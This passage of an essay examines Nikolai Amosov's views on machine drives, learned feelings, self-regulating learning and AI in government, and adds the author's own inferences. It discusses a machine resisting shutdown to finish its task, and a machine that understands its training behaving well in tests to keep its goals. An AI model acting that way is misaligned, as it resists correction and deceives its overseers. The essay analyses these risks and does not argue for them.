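In Amosov's model, a machine's first drives would come from its designer, but learning could later change them. He described both stages in some detail for people and only sketched them for machines.

### Whom a programme serves

Amosov sorted the programmes of living things by whether they serve the individual, its kin or its species. Natural selection shaped these programmes, and they look purposeful because species with worse ones died out. They often conflict, and different ones prevail at different times of life. People also have programmes that society imposes on them, which may benefit neither the person nor the family.

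Amosov thought that similar conflicts remain inside any system made of smaller ones, and that the larger system only suppresses them. Every cell tends to multiply, for example, and the body's regulating systems hold it back. When they fail, the result can be cancer, which he traced to the cell's programme for multiplying.

In the 2002 Encyclopedia, Amosov sorted machine minds in a similar way. "Reason as an instrument" works for an owner who sets its task, while "reason as a personality" works "for itself" and has at least programmes for self-assertion and survival. The difference is whether the machine ultimately serves its owner's criteria or its own. Acting independently doesn't distinguish them, since a designer could enable even the instrument to do so in unfamiliar surroundings.

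On this account, a machine would try to survive only if its designer gave it a programme for survival. But *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once somebody switches it off. The same reasoning could apply to Amosov's scheme, since a mind that imagines the results of its actions could foresee that a shutdown would leave its owner's task unfinished. Even a machine built as an instrument, with no need to survive, might therefore resist being switched off unless its designer had also given it a reason to accept shutdown.

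### Feelings that upbringing instils

Choosing a machine's needs would not fully determine how it behaves. Amosov thought that persistent training can teach people to respond to a situation with an action that society wants but that does them no biological good. The feeling instilled with this action can become strong enough to inhibit the natural response, as when a soldier's sense of duty keeps him at his post despite his fear. Instilled feelings can even stop bodily processes from serving their biological purpose. Amosov believed that society became possible because the newer parts of the human cortex can override instinct in this way.

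Language extends the effect because words can create models of things nobody has seen. Amosov's example was hell, which can affect believers at least as strongly as anything they have seen.

Amosov's later estimates of the importance of convictions were lower. Respondents to his newspaper survey rated convictions only about 30 per cent as important as needs. He added that this probably varies a great deal, since fanatics will die for an abstract idea, but he considered such people extremely rare.

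Amosov did not work out what this would mean for a machine's designer, so the rest of this argument is an inference. A designer could decide which needs the machine starts with, what makes each one rise and how much it counts. Amosov thought ideas spread among people only when they appeal to some biological need, so leaving a need out might also keep the machine from forming some convictions later. But the designer could not decide in advance which feelings the machine would learn, or how strong they would become.

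In the earlier example, the machine with a low battery expected a pleasure of 2 from pleasing its owner by inspecting an unfamiliar object. Suppose this expected pleasure grows by a tenth each time the owner praises the machine for an inspection, and nothing else changes.

| Inspections praised | Expected pleasure from pleasing the owner | Energy need above which the machine charges instead |
|---|---|---|
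| 0 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| 13 | 6.9 | None, since the scale ends at 10 |

After thirteen rounds of praise, the machine would choose to inspect the object even when its need for energy was at its maximum, so its battery could run out. This could happen even though the need for energy still works as the designer intended and the owner only wanted to encourage a useful habit.

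An upper limit on this one feeling would solve the problem. If the feeling could never exceed 3, the machine would always choose to charge once its energy need passed 7.2. But a machine that creates new models may acquire feelings that its designer did not foresee. The designer could limit all learned feelings, but that would weaken the useful ones too. If one of the machine's original drives turned out to be dangerous, a learned sense of duty might hold it back.

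### How learning changes the drives

The praise in this example changed only one feeling, but Amosov thought that in people such changes spread. When someone becomes absorbed in something, the models involved grow stronger with use, other models form around them, and eventually all of the person's programmes change. Two people who are otherwise alike may therefore develop very differently after an influence that seemed trivial. If feedback from the world is too weak to correct the process, the strengthened models can distort everything the person believes about the present and the future, which Amosov thought ends in mental illness.

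In the Encyclopedia, Amosov separated two abilities that contribute to such changes. "Learnability" is the capacity to store new models, and "educability" is the capacity for needs to change as criteria. As a precaution, which Amosov did not propose, a designer could let a machine learn facts while keeping its criteria fixed.

The precaution would have prevented the trouble with the battery, but the machine's behaviour could still change. A curious machine with unchanging criteria might discover that it learns most about an object by taking it apart. Its need for information would be the same, but it would now satisfy that need by destroying things. To prevent this, the designer would have to include in the original criteria the owner's interest in keeping the objects intact, and do the same for everything else the machine might damage.

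### Whether anyone can regulate self-learning

Amosov raised the problem of changing programmes in 1968, while explaining why he wanted machines to help control complex systems such as society. He thought human thinking has three defects: it is limited, it is subjective, and it gets carried away by favoured ideas. Machines would share the first two, but he hoped they would at least avoid the third. He then expressed a doubt, because a complex model has to teach itself and so its original programmes will change.

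Amosov answered the doubt in one sentence, saying that such learning can be regulated. He did not explain how, and in the next paragraph he turned to the uses of computers in control.

Amosov proposed that a controller should try each step on a model before applying it to the real system, then correct the model according to what happened. He gave the example of cooling a patient's body for surgery with a heart-lung machine, where nobody can fully predict how the body will react. Engineers could use a similar method with a learning machine by letting a copy learn first, testing how its behaviour had changed, and passing the change on to the original only if they approved of it.

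The brochure also contains reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Amosov wrote that a controlling system simpler than its object can't, in principle, model it very accurately. Doctors and teachers succeed anyway because bodies and minds themselves correct many of the errors. This help disappears when the object is in a bad state, as with a gravely ill patient. By the same reasoning, people would have most trouble regulating a machine more complex than themselves when its own safeguards had failed. A full copy would be as complex as the original, which removes part of the difficulty, but people would still have to think of the right tests and understand the results.

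Amosov held that all control consists of keeping certain criteria constant, and that this becomes impossible over long periods once a system is complex enough to change its own structure. He recommended correcting the controller's model as these changes accumulate. Regulating a machine's learning would then be a permanent job, and approving its first set of drives would provide little assurance about later ones.

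In the Encyclopedia, Amosov listed what limits self-organisation in people. They have to eat, protect themselves and live with others, which leaves little energy for ideas detached from ordinary life. Their nerve cells restrict memory and abstract thought. Society teaches them standard ways of behaving, and they tend by nature to imitate others. As a result, self-organisation usually helps people fit into their surroundings.

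Few of these limits would automatically apply to a machine. Engineers could expand its memory, and it would need to get along with people only if they made it depend on people or want their approval. Amosov thought that a powerful mind built from artificial neurons would need teaching and upbringing "like a child", which might supply the third limit. But he immediately called this idea a fantasy, because he expected real artificial intelligence to run on ordinary computers.

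The changes that worried Amosov in 1968 are unplanned and come from use alone. He later added in the Encyclopedia that people who observe their own thoughts can deliberately train their minds toward a chosen goal, or become fixed on false ideas. He believed that programmers could already reproduce this self-observation in a very limited machine. He did not say how self-observation would affect the regulation of the machine's learning, but it could make regulation harder. A machine that understood how its training worked might behave as its trainers wanted during tests, to keep goals they would otherwise change. Good behaviour in a test would then be weaker evidence that the learning had gone well.

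### Machines that surpass people

The simplest of Amosov's ideas about how a machine might surpass its makers requires no drives. In 1968, he imagined many scientists each writing a program that modelled one part of a complex system, then joining the programs into one working model. He called the result "smarter" than all its makers together because it could reveal effects that none of them could work out in their heads.

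He also placed machines at the end of a classification of complex systems, arranged by how much each can change itself.

| System | How it changes |
|---|---|
| Cell | Mutation |
| Animal with a cerebral cortex | Limited self-organisation through learned links in the cortex |
| Human society | Extensive self-organisation through creativity and the making of things |
| Hypothetical system of machines | Unlimited self-organisation and spread |

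The machine system could have any structure and use many different codes for its models. Amosov did not say what it would pursue or whether people would have any place in it, and he said it might never arise. He was more definite about the near term. Computers at the time carried out people's will in controlling things, but he expected them to acquire their own links with nature, technology, people and even books.

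In 1974, Amosov predicted that models of intelligence would eventually surpass people. By then he no longer doubted this, at least for individual minds. He also thought artificial intelligence could greatly accelerate science.

Amosov later admitted in the Encyclopedia that his enthusiasm for overtaking people had faded, especially when he considered the brain's 100 billion nerve cells, each with a thousand or more connections. He cheered up when he learned that a program on the internet could search all thirty volumes of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia for thousands of users at once. He concluded that an effort comparable to decoding the human genome could probably reproduce a considerable part of the mind's abilities. He also thought that the speed of electronics could make up for the brain's greater complexity.

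In the same book he imagined artificial intelligence progressing from a monitor and adviser to a controller. Its most advanced form would have a centre for its own "I", and he thought civilisations beyond Earth without people would need such a mind. Elsewhere he wrote that reason would be boundless in a world of future artificial intelligences. These ideas resemble the machine system of 1968, but he still did not specify the needs that would drive it.

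### Artificial intelligence in government

On Earth, Amosov expected artificial intelligence to supplement government by reproducing the algorithm for running a society. It might eventually take over many of society's mental functions, meet citizens' needs and instil new convictions in them to soften their biological egoism. His survey suggested that egoism outweighs altruism twenty to one. But he thought that satisfying needs sensibly and teaching the right convictions could change human psychology by 20 to 40 per cent, enough in theory to bring humanity into balance with nature.

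Amosov thought it unlikely that people could entrust a state, a patient or a young person's upbringing to artificial intelligence in the near future, because such systems are complex and keep changing themselves. He expected it only to advise at first. He wanted scientists and politicians to work with artificial intelligences and govern states together, and predicted that realists would dismiss this as "technocratic ravings".

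The proposal leaves open who would choose the convictions. In 1968, Amosov had suggested judging a society by its citizens' happiness, its stability and its capacity for progress. He measured happiness by adding up pleasant and unpleasant feelings. A machine that pursued happiness in this sense could give people more of what they want or change what they want. Since satisfaction fades as people adapt, changing their wants might look like the more lasting solution. Amosov did not discuss this possibility.

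He did recognise a more general form of the problem. When the controller is part of the system it controls, as a government is part of society, the goal changes while the controller pursues it, and so do the people in control. Artificial intelligence would make this harder to correct if citizens were expected to judge its criteria while it was shaping their convictions.

The brochure also says that a controller draws energy from its own programmes, which keeps it working toward its goal even when the object it controls resists. Amosov wrote that the outcome will be dismal if the controller's energy is high, its model of the object is crude and feedback is weak. He was describing controllers in general, but a government machine with strong drives, a simplified model of its citizens and little reason to heed their objections would meet all three conditions.

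### Whether he saw a danger

The Encyclopedia's chapters on reason, artificial intelligence and the distant future contain no explicit warning about machines that pursue goals of their own. Amosov came closest when he remarked that the road to a creative artificial mind would be very long and its results for "human" civilisation were quite unclear. He put "human" in quotation marks without explaining why. In a discussion of changes to human heredity, he also asked readers to imagine artificial intelligence combined with eugenics and asked whether they found the prospect tempting or frightening. He left the question unanswered.

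Another passage suggests a source of conflict, although Amosov did not present it as a threat. He wrote that any mind seems unreasonable to another mind, even a less capable one, that judges it by different criteria. He thought that the peculiarities of individual minds prevent people from understanding one another and would later do the same to artificial intelligences. A machine could therefore act reasonably by its own criteria and still do things that people considered senseless or harmful.

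Amosov was more worried about people. He twice asked whether reason could save humanity, meaning whether reason could improve faster than unreasonable people and communities did damage. He had no definite answer, but he doubted that natural reason could manage it alone and hoped artificial intelligence would help.
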